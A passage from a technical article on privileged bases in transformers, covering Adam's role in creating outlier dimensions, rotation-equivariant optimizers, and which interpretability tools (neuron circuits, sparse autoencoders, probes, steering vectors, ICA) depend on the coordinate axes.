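The outliers therefore lie along the axes in which the layers store their weights. This is evidence against rounding as the cause, because the additions to the stream happen along other axes, which have no heavy tails. It is consistent with Adam as the cause, because Adam keeps its averages along the axes of the stored weights. It also suggests that a single layer has only a small effect, and that heavy tails require many layers adding to the same coordinates.

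Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam as an explanation by elimination, because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left. They didn't train a model without it, and they wrote that some unidentified mechanism could also be involved. They called their case that rounding wasn't the cause strong but not completely airtight.

### Replacing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus trained their 12-million-parameter model twice on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause of the privileged basis.

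The experiment used one small model, but the SGD result agrees with the symmetry argument, which applies to transformers of any size, so there is little reason to expect a different result at larger scale. Both runs used momentum, which suggests that Adam's rescaling explains the difference between them. The experiment can't show whether Adam is enough by itself or whether the effect also depends on other parts of the model. Excess kurtosis also measures only what lies along the axes, so the SGD model could have had equally large features in other directions. In that case, Adam would align large features with the axes rather than create them.

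*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared more optimizers, using GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which works like Adam but along different axes. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step, and rotates the step back.

Most of their models also used a modified softmax. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Heads then tend to put the weight on the first token, which is also where the largest outliers occur. The modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

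| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization gains | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one for all coordinates | 137 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (rescaling, no momentum) | modified | one for all coordinates | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | modified | one for all coordinates | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | modified | one for all coordinates | 0.2 | 33.4 |
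| OrthoAdam | modified | one for all coordinates | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | standard | one for all coordinates | 320 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one per coordinate | 378 | 26.7 |

The first five rows support the claim that Adam causes the heavy tails. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's rescaling and trains about as well, but does not produce them. At 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together also lowered the excess kurtosis of tokens after the first from 349 to 0 without worsening perplexity.

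The last two rows complicate this. The heavy tails came back when each coordinate had its own gain. That is unsurprising, because these gains single out the axes, but under Adam the tails appear with or without them. The result for the standard softmax is harder to explain. Softmax acts on scores between tokens, which don't depend on the choice of axes, and OrthoAdam's own axes are random. By the symmetry argument, something else in the set-up must distinguish the axes of the stream.

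The standard softmax mostly affects the first token. In a longer run with a 130-million-parameter model, switching to OrthoAdam while keeping the standard softmax lowered excess kurtosis from 139 to 17 for later tokens, but only from 512 to 443 for the first token.

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) varied the strength of Adam's rescaling. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the denominators more alike, so the update becomes more like the gradient. They measured outliers with another form of kurtosis, computed from each coordinate's typical size across tokens. It equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter model, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered this score from 61 to 44. SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam along axes computed from the gradients, lowered it to 5 and reached a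 better perplexity. A smaller learning rate also reduced outliers.

He and colleagues also removed most of the outliers while keeping Adam, by taking out the normalization layers and making other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, the ordinary design exceeded 600 on their measure of outliers, while the new one stayed below 10 with about the same loss. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalization before each layer and an optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately. Adam is a major cause of outlier dimensions, but its effect depends heavily on the architecture.

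### Which optimizers depend on the axes

Many optimizers besides Adam adapt their step sizes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a test for whether an update rule depends on the axes. The test uses a model whose output depends on matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ and $V$ with $UQ$ and $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, leaves the product unchanged, because $UQ(VQ)^\top = UQQ^\top V^\top = UV^\top$.

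The rotation turns the gradient matrix $G$ into $GQ$. A rule $\Phi$ that uses only the current gradient is rotation-equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q$ for every $Q$. Singh proves that this holds exactly when the rule has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

Here $H$ can be any matrix that depends on $G$ only through $GG^\top$. These rules qualify because rotating $G$ leaves $GG^\top$ unchanged, so $H$ stays the same and the update gains a factor of $Q$. The harder half of the proof, which builds on earlier work, shows that no other rules qualify. For example, a rule that applies one fixed nonlinear function to every gradient entry always fails, just as an elementwise nonlinearity fails to commute with rotations inside an MLP layer. Adam's first step is close to such a rule, with the sign as the function.

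Optimizers with memory require separate proofs. Singh shows that gradient descent with momentum, Shampoo and Muon are equivariant. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with its nearest orthogonal matrix. A variant of Adam called scalar-Adam is also equivariant because it divides all entries by one shared number. Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, Lion and signum (which uses only the signs of the momentum) are not equivariant.

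Singh then used these nine optimizers to recover a hidden $40 \times 40$ matrix from too few random measurements to determine it uniquely. The matrix had rank 3, meaning that three pairs of vectors are enough to build it. All nine optimizers fitted the measurements almost perfectly, but they found different matrices. The equivariant optimizers came closer to the hidden one, with a relative error of at most 0.313 in any run, compared with at least 0.337 for the others. Adam's average error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201.

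Axis dependence accounts for only part of that gap. Singh built another variant of Adam that shares step sizes along each row, which restores equivariance but keeps some of the unevenness. Its error was 0.461, so about 30% of the difference between Adam and scalar-Adam comes from the broken symmetry. The rest comes from giving weak directions relatively large steps, which weakens gradient descent's tendency to fit the strongest directions first. The two groups of optimizers also overlap in some other settings. Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the learning rate declined over a longer period, and Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes.

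The same symmetry exists inside an attention head without rotary position encoding, where the scores depend on the query and key weights only through $W_Q^\top W_K$. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each head. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the two models continued to compute the same function to within rounding error.

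Under Adam, they separated on the first step. Their outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as they did after a tiny random change to the weights. By the end of training, the relative difference between their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ was 56%. The product doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so Adam had found a different solution rather than a rotated copy of the same one. This shows that the axes influence what a head learns, but not that its individual query and key coordinates acquire meanings.

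### What Adam gains from the standard axes

If Adam depends on the axes, it might learn better with the usual ones. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues rotated each gradient, let Adam compute an update from it, and rotated the update back. A rotation matrix for all the weights would be far too large to store, so they combined random reorderings with many smaller rotations. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer. It hardly affected a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

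The damage depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Mixing weights only within each layer did less harm than mixing them across the whole network. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same output did no harm and helped GPT-2 slightly. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, each output has one weight per stream coordinate, so this rotation removes the stream's axes from Adam's calculation for that matrix.

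The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues did the same for every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, also without hurting performance. Adam's benefit from the standard axes therefore probably comes from elsewhere, such as separate step sizes for different layers or neurons. Maes and colleagues found that a global rotation made the running averages of squared gradients more alike, which leaves Adam with less variation to adapt to. Adam also trained GPT-2 faster than it did in the standard axes when each layer's gradient was rotated into axes computed from its singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a matrix acts most strongly.

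DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) showed in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that changing the axes can also change what a network learns. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate one cluster of points in a plane from two others, where the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. After the researchers rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, and it was worse than gradient descent's.

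They proved a version of this for sign descent, which applies the rule of Adam's first step at every step and keeps no memory of earlier gradients. For any nontrivial rotation, there is a dataset on which sign descent learns a bent boundary before the rotation and the diagonal line $x_1 = -x_2$ after it. Running Adam along axes computed from the gradients restored the bent boundary at every angle. The example is artificial, but it shows that an advantage of Adam can depend on how the data line up with the axes.

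### Why a few coordinates grow so large

Adam's dependence on the axes explains how outliers can lie along them, but not why there are outliers. A single step can make the coordinates of an update more equal, as when Adam turned $(3,1)$ into $(1,1)$ in the worked example. A vector whose entries all have the same size, half positive and half negative, has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Yet over thousands of steps, Adam produces a few coordinates hundreds of times larger than the rest.

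One possible reason is that Adam amplifies small gradients that keep the same sign. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step. Both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are then 0.001, so Adam moves the weight by the full learning rate each step, 1,000 times as far as SGD would with the same learning rate. If another weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1, its $\hat m$ stays near zero and it barely moves. A coordinate that receives a weak but steady push could therefore grow for a long time.

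*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports evidence for this in Pythia models, which were trained with weight decay, a method that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The researchers looked at the weights that write to large coordinates and measured how strongly the gradient pushed them to grow. The raw push was about 0.0001 of the weights' size, far below the decay rate of 0.01, so on its own it would have let the weights shrink. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded the decay rate for the large coordinates and was near zero for randomly chosen ones. In smaller models the researchers trained themselves, stronger decay lowered the large coordinates' peak, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the decay rate.

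Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, reports a similar build-up in the weights of a 51-million-parameter model. With Adam and weight decay, one direction accounted for about 80% of each block's squared movement from its starting point, although the gradients of individual batches hardly pointed along it. This support is indirect because Xu did not measure outlier coordinates. Xu also examined the sum of 200 updates, in which any steady push stands out more than it does in one noisy gradient.

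The steady push could exist because large values are useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that networks use outliers for rescaling. A very large coordinate raises the vector's root-mean-square size, so the next normalization shrinks all the other coordinates more. For example, if 1,279 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 36, normalization reduces the ordinary ones to about 0.7. Models trained with much smaller activations, even with Adam, when the architecture provided another way to rescale.

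*S2D* (2026) takes the opposite view, that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of the optimizer. Part of its evidence is that rotating the basis removes outliers without loss of performance. This shows that a network doesn't need its large values to lie on the axes. But rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the network may still need the large magnitude.

The two views are compatible if usefulness determines how large the vector is and Adam determines which coordinates hold the large values. McClendon and colleagues studied another possible use of large values at the first token, which is reducing gradients. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so it collects gradients from them, and normalization divides these gradients by the vector's root-mean-square size. When the researchers removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed in line with the size of the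 whole vector, whichever coordinate they removed. A long vector in any direction would have the same effect, so this use doesn't explain why the vector would align with an axis.

Later layers don't shrink a coordinate once it is large, though in principle they could subtract the excess. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) examined three Llama models and one Qwen model, each with between 5 and 10 very large coordinates. Most of the matrices that read from the stream had unusually small weights for these coordinates, so the coordinates had little influence on what the layers computed. The matrices that write to the stream didn't have unusually small weights there, and the layers kept adding to the same coordinates. During training, the small reading weights appeared before the MLP layers began to amplify these coordinates.

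The researchers then trained models in which some of the reading matrices could not ignore any direction. The outliers shrank but did not disappear, and other matrices developed weak reading instead. This helps explain why outliers persist through the layers, but not why they lie along the axes, because a matrix can ignore any other direction just as easily as an axis.

Chance appears to determine which coordinates grow. In three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds, McClendon and colleagues found no overlap between the three largest coordinates at the first token. In the copy they followed most closely, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Between step 16,000 and the end, their share of the vector's squared length rose from 55% to 99% as most of the other large coordinates shrank. Adam's rescaled push was about as strong for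 the coordinates that shrank as for those that stayed large, so it can't explain why these three stayed large.

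## Which interpretability tools need the axes

Losing a privileged basis would matter mainly to researchers whose tools depend on it. To test whether a tool does, a researcher could use it to analyze a layer's activations, then repeat the whole analysis from the start after someone else has multiplied all the activations by the same secret rotation. If the researcher reaches the same conclusions both times, the tool doesn't need the axes.

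We rotate only the recorded copies of the activations, while the network still runs on the original values. The test therefore also works for MLP neurons, where a rotation inside the network would cause the lasting damage that Brown and colleagues measured. If a tool changes activations, we rotate the changed values back before the network continues.

A tool needs the axes only if it still fails on rotated activations after researchers repeat the analysis. Most tools store numbers that fit only the coordinates in which researchers computed them, so they fail on rotated activations until someone refits them. Repeating the analysis doesn't help with a neuron-level tool, because the neurons are no longer among the coordinates.

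| Tool | What researchers do with it | Result of repeating the analysis after a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions | Describe in words what activates one neuron | Each coordinate is a mixture of all neurons |
| Neuron circuits | Find the few neurons behind a behaviour | The circuit needs far more coordinates |
| Neuron steering | Change one neuron's activation | Every neuron changes slightly |
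| Sparse probes | Predict a property from a few coordinates | Accuracy can fall |
| Linear probes | Predict a property from the whole vector | Same predictions |
| Steering vectors | Add a direction to the activations | Same effect |
| Sparse autoencoders, transcoders | Learn a dictionary of sparse features | An equally good dictionary exists |
| Activation patching | Copy a whole activation vector from one run into another | Same effect |
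| Text explanations | Train a model to describe activations in words | Equally good explanations are possible |

### Single neurons

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. If one neuron has an activation of 1 and the rest are at 0, a random rotation spreads that activation over all 14,336 coordinates, with a typical size of about 1/120 in each. The 1,800 values largest in magnitude contain only about half of the neuron's squared activation, and any other active neuron would also add a little to the same coordinates.

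Researchers would lose more from a rotation if the neurons were useful before it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found them hard to interpret. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Forcing the neurons to be active less often didn't stop them from having several unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though there is no superposition.

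Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in modern models are much easier to understand. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata attributes the earlier pessimism about neurons to weak tools and to architectures that trained their later layers poorly. Many of the remaining mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

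Cammarata presents this as an informal working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for counting an activation and on what counts as a single function. If the percentages are roughly right, interpretability researchers would lose much more from removing the neuron axes than one would expect from the 2023 results.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues measured how many neurons a behaviour involves. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark of sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" instead of "has". De Varda and colleagues cited their result as evidence that MLP neurons carry information about features.

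They estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They then built a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, from the units with the highest estimates. They chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 others.

The faithfulness test kept the circuit and fixed everything else at its average activation, so a result of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full score difference. The completeness test fixed the circuit at its average activation and kept everything else, so a result of 0 means the rest of the network reproduces none of that difference.

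The researchers compared units from several places in the network, including an MLP layer's neurons and the coordinates of its output after the down-projection. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. Earlier studies had used the output coordinates as their "neuron" baseline, which made sparse autoencoder features look better by comparison.

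RelP, a better way of estimating neurons' contributions, made the neuron circuits smaller still. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradient along the way, but its estimates can be noisy in deep networks. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and part of the MLP nonlinearity as constants, and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

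With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, but with RelP they were about the same size. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were also far smaller than output-coordinate circuits and competitive with autoencoder circuits.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of Llama answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling the activations in a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched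 the answer from the capital to the state.

Even a small circuit can be hard to read. One important neuron in the verb task has an automatic description that includes the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". A closer look showed that its negative activations marked plural subjects in English, while its positive ones seemed to mark plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A full circuit also has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The researchers excluded 12 neurons from the Dallas circuit by hand because those neurons were active on every input.

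### What could explain the hundredfold gap

Arora and colleagues suggest that circuits made of neurons are smaller than circuits made of the layer's outputs because the elementwise nonlinearity gives neurons a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. The layer's arithmetic supports this, because a neuron's column of the down-projection generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit made of output coordinates has to keep most of those coordinates to keep one neuron's contribution, so it also keeps the contributions of every other neuron.

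But neurons and outputs differ in more than their axes. There are 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates, so a circuit made of neurons can be chosen more finely. The output coordinates with the highest estimates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the neurons were spread through the network, so a circuit made of outputs may have missed earlier steps of the computation.

Gating could also help make circuits small. The product of two independent Gaussian variables has an excess kurtosis of 6, so even a gated layer with random weights would have a few very active neurons on any input. The estimated contributions of neurons did have a wider spread and more outliers than those of other units. This would still be an effect of the neuron axes, but it wouldn't require any neuron to have a consistent meaning across tasks.

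A more direct test would be to rotate the 14,336 activations, trace a circuit through the rotated coordinates, and undo the rotation before the down-projection. The layer, the number of units and the model's outputs would stay the same, so if the circuit grew from 200 units to many thousands, the change of axes would have to be the reason.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders has a similar weakness, because the Llama autoencoders learned their features from the residual stream and from the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not from the neuron activations. The results show that neurons compare well with the autoencoders people currently use for circuits, but an autoencoder trained on neuron activations might produce smaller circuits.

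Arora and colleagues suggest that recent architectures may favour this sparsity. Gated layers may be able to hold more features while keeping activations sparse, and mixture-of-experts layers enforce sparsity by sending each token to only a few of many sub-networks. If so, efforts to make models more efficient have so far made neurons more useful to interpretability researchers.

### Why sparse autoencoders can absorb a rotation

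The sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues computes feature activations $f$ from an activation vector $x$, and then a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero.

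Suppose we rotate every activation, so that the autoencoder receives $Rx$. We replace the encoder $W_e$ with $W_eR^\top$, the decoder $W_d$ with $RW_d$, and the bias $b_d$ with $Rb_d$. The feature activations become

$$\text{ReLU}\big(W_eR^\top(Rx-Rb_d)+b_e\big) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big) = f$$

The feature activations $f$ are the same as before. The reconstruction becomes $RW_d f + Rb_d = R\hat x$, and a rotation preserves distances, so the error is also the same.

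Every autoencoder for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same error and sparsity. Each feature is active on the same tokens in both, so a description of it would still be true. This holds for any layer, including the MLP's hidden layer.

Transcoders are similar, but they predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The encoder can absorb a rotation of the input, and the decoder can absorb a different rotation of the output.

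Autoencoders have privileged axes of their own because they apply ReLU to each entry of their dictionary. Without such an axis-dependent step, good reconstruction would not determine the features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation, gives the same reconstruction because $WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$, but the individual entries now mix the old ones. Autoencoders therefore rely on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active, to determine which directions count as features. These directions don't have to lie along the axes of the activations.

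### Training an autoencoder with Adam

The algebra shows that an equally good autoencoder exists for the rotated activations, but training may not find it. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, so rotating the activations could lead to a different dictionary.

Singh measured such an effect in the matrix-recovery task. With the data fixed, rotating the starting weights changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Gradient descent and scalar-Adam each found the same matrix with or without the rotation, to within rounding error.

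In that task, all choices of axes are equally good on average, because neither the loss nor the random starting weights favour any of them. This argument doesn't cover autoencoders, because rotating the activations changes which autoencoder weights fit them, so some axes could be better for Adam than others.

Outlier dimensions might make an autoencoder's features depend on the axes when it is trained with Adam. In the original coordinates, Adam can rescale the updates to an outlier dimension's weights separately. A rotation spreads the large values over every coordinate, so no weights handle the outlier dimension alone. One could test this by training the same autoencoder on original and rotated activations and comparing the features. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent would show whether Adam caused any difference.

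An experiment in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* comes close to this, though it reuses a trained autoencoder instead of training a new one. McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m to eight other copies trained from different random seeds. In the middle and later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted a rotation between each pair of models and applied it to the activations before using the autoencoder. With this change, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

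This overstates how many features the models share. In a smaller model, McCann's autoencoders also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so good reconstruction is easy to achieve. A stricter test checks whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation explains a substantial part of the difference between the models, but far from all of it.

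Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each copy, the feature directions in intermediate layers matched closely before any correction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. A random rotation between two models should also rotate their feature directions, and the best match among several thousand in 512 dimensions would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept most of them, in which case their directions would match regardless of the activations.

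### Probes, steering vectors and patching

A linear probe predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a weighted sum of all coordinates, $a \cdot x$. If a rotation $R$ turns $x$ into $Rx$, the weights $Ra$ give the same answer, because $(Ra)\cdot(Rx) = a \cdot x$. A penalty on the squared length of $a$ also stays the same. With this penalty, the usual probes, such as logistic regression, have only one best solution, so even Adam should reach it if training runs long enough.

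A probe limited to a few coordinates depends on the axes. If all the relevant information is in one of two coordinates, a 45-degree rotation spreads it over both, and a one-coordinate probe performs worse. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values also makes a probe depend on the axes, because the penalty favours weights concentrated on a few coordinates.

Researchers often compute a steering vector $v$ by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. Adding $v$ to the activations might make the model's output more positive, for example. If we rotate each activation $x$ to $Rx$, the steering vector becomes $Rv$, and their sum is $R(x+v)$. After we undo the rotation, the network receives $x+v$, so the rotation doesn't change the effect of steering.

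Unless it is rotated to match another model's coordinates, a steering vector works only in the coordinates it came from. McCann moved three steering vectors between copies of Pythia-70m without rotating them, and they changed the other copies' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. This measures only the size of the change, not its meaning, but such a large excess suggests that the vectors disrupted the other copies instead of steering them.

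In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, they might copy the activation at the word "Paris" into a sentence about Rome. The choice of coordinates affects the result when they copy single coordinates, but not when they copy the whole vector.

### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools translate a whole activation vector into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model for this, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and is trained to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards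 the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

No step in this procedure singles out a coordinate. The reconstructor ends with a learned linear map, which can absorb a rotation, and the training loss is a distance, which a rotation doesn't change. Because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the original model, it would have to learn to undo the rotation, but one extra matrix before its first layer would be enough to do this.

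These descriptions have a different weakness: they can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right. The descriptions also leave out some information. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The researchers checked some explanations by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the explanation back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, it changed the rhyme about half the time.

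Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking networks down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on uses for safety, such as inspecting activations for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words. Whole-vector tools can do this without a privileged basis if they are reliable enough. Explaining how a model computes something is harder without small units to trace.

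### Finding directions without axes

Without special axes, a researcher needs other evidence to find the feature directions. Linear probes use labels, while the Jacobian lens uses a direction's effect on later computation. The lens reads concepts from a layer using average gradients, which measure how sensitive later results are to each change in the activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and giving less weight to groups with poor readouts. The improved lens still uses one matrix $J$ per layer. If the activations are rotated by $R$, then $JR^\top$ produces the same readouts.

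The third clue is the statistical pattern of the activations, which their average size alone doesn't capture. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. If two features vary equally and independently, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane fits equally well. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that rotating the directions PCA uses doesn't change its loss but generally destroys sparsity. A method that looks for sparse features can therefore find directions that PCA cannot.

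Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this extra information. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes ICA as looking for a linear representation whose components are as statistically independent as possible. ICA assumes that the activations are a linear mixture $x = As$ of independent sources $s$ and tries to recover the sources without knowing $A$. If we first rescale and rotate the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the only remaining unknown is a rotation.

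If the sources are Gaussian, no method can find that rotation from the activations. The probability density of independent Gaussian values with equal variance depends only on the vector's length, so rotating the data doesn't change their distribution.

Non-Gaussian sources do leave a trace, because a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to a Gaussian than the sources are. Suppose two independent sources have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, now measured over many tokens along one direction. Along a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first source, the excess kurtosis is

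$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

The excess kurtosis equals $\kappa$ at 0 and 90 degrees, where the direction coincides with one of the sources, and falls to $\kappa/2$ at 45 degrees. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, and midway between two such features it is about 47.5. ICA can recover the sources, up to their order, sign and scale, by searching for the directions where excess kurtosis is most extreme, provided at most one source is Gaussian.

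A rotated residual stream can keep readable features even though its coordinates look Gaussian. The test from Elhage and colleagues compares the coordinates of one token's vector, whereas ICA compares many tokens along one direction. A rotation only changes where the heavy-tailed directions point, so ICA can still find them.

Language features only partly fit the assumptions of ICA. They aren't independent, since a text about Paris is more likely to mention France. Standard ICA also finds at most as many directions as there are coordinates, but in superposition there are more features than coordinates. Sparse autoencoders can learn more directions than coordinates, but this requires assuming that few features are active at once.

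Finding sparse directions doesn't prove that a model learned them. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Automatic descriptions of the features often scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in larger models. But the features were simpler and often responded to a single token. Unlike features in trained models, they didn't become more complex in later layers. Words are already sparse in text, and a random network may preserve enough of that structure for the autoencoder to find.

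### Privileged directions that are not axes

Sometimes a network treats one direction very differently from others for reasons unrelated to the coordinate axes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, five separately trained small transformers learned to check nested brackets using the same frozen input and output weights. A steering vector for nesting depth worked about equally well in all five, because the shared output weights fixed its direction without making any coordinate special. A vector that depended mainly on the models' internal layers didn't transfer.

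The direction with the most variance can also be unusually important. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fixing the activation along that direction at its average hurt each of eight models more than doing the same to random directions. The loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats, and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. Fixing random directions changed either loss by less than 0.01.

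The role of this direction seems to differ between models. When the researchers used a separate average for each token position, Llama's loss returned to 2.60, so the variation between texts at the same position hardly mattered. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44. The direction of most variance could still lie close to a coordinate axis in these models, because one very large outlier dimension would pull it there. PCA would find it either way, even after a rotation.

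Guda proposes a privileged direction that changes with the predicted token. It is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. In a range of language models, this row was about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations varied most across prompts. Guda treats this near-right angle as a sign of unusual structure.

The angle itself is weak evidence. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is typically within one degree of 90. An angle three to six degrees away from 90 therefore means the predicted token's vector is slightly more aligned with the main directions than expected by chance.

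Guda also changed the activations while models wrote text. After removing the predicted token's direction, Guda used a fixed rotation to scramble the activations along the few directions with the most remaining variance. The output usually changed at the first or second token, compared with about 23 tokens on average when Guda scrambled a random 12-dimensional subspace. This shows that the high-variance directions matter to the output. But the random subspace probably contained much less of the activation, so scrambling it was a smaller change, and closeness to the prediction may not explain the difference.

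Unembedding vectors and the high-variance directions found by PCA rotate with the residual stream, so they would remain useful in a model without special axes. But they don't replace neurons, because PCA finds only perpendicular directions, and an unembedding vector relates an activation to one possible output token, which is little help in understanding intermediate steps.

### What neurons offer that learned features do not

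Neurons come with the model, so researchers can study them without training anything or choosing how many features to look for. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model and had to choose the size of the dictionary, from 512 to 131,072 features. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several.

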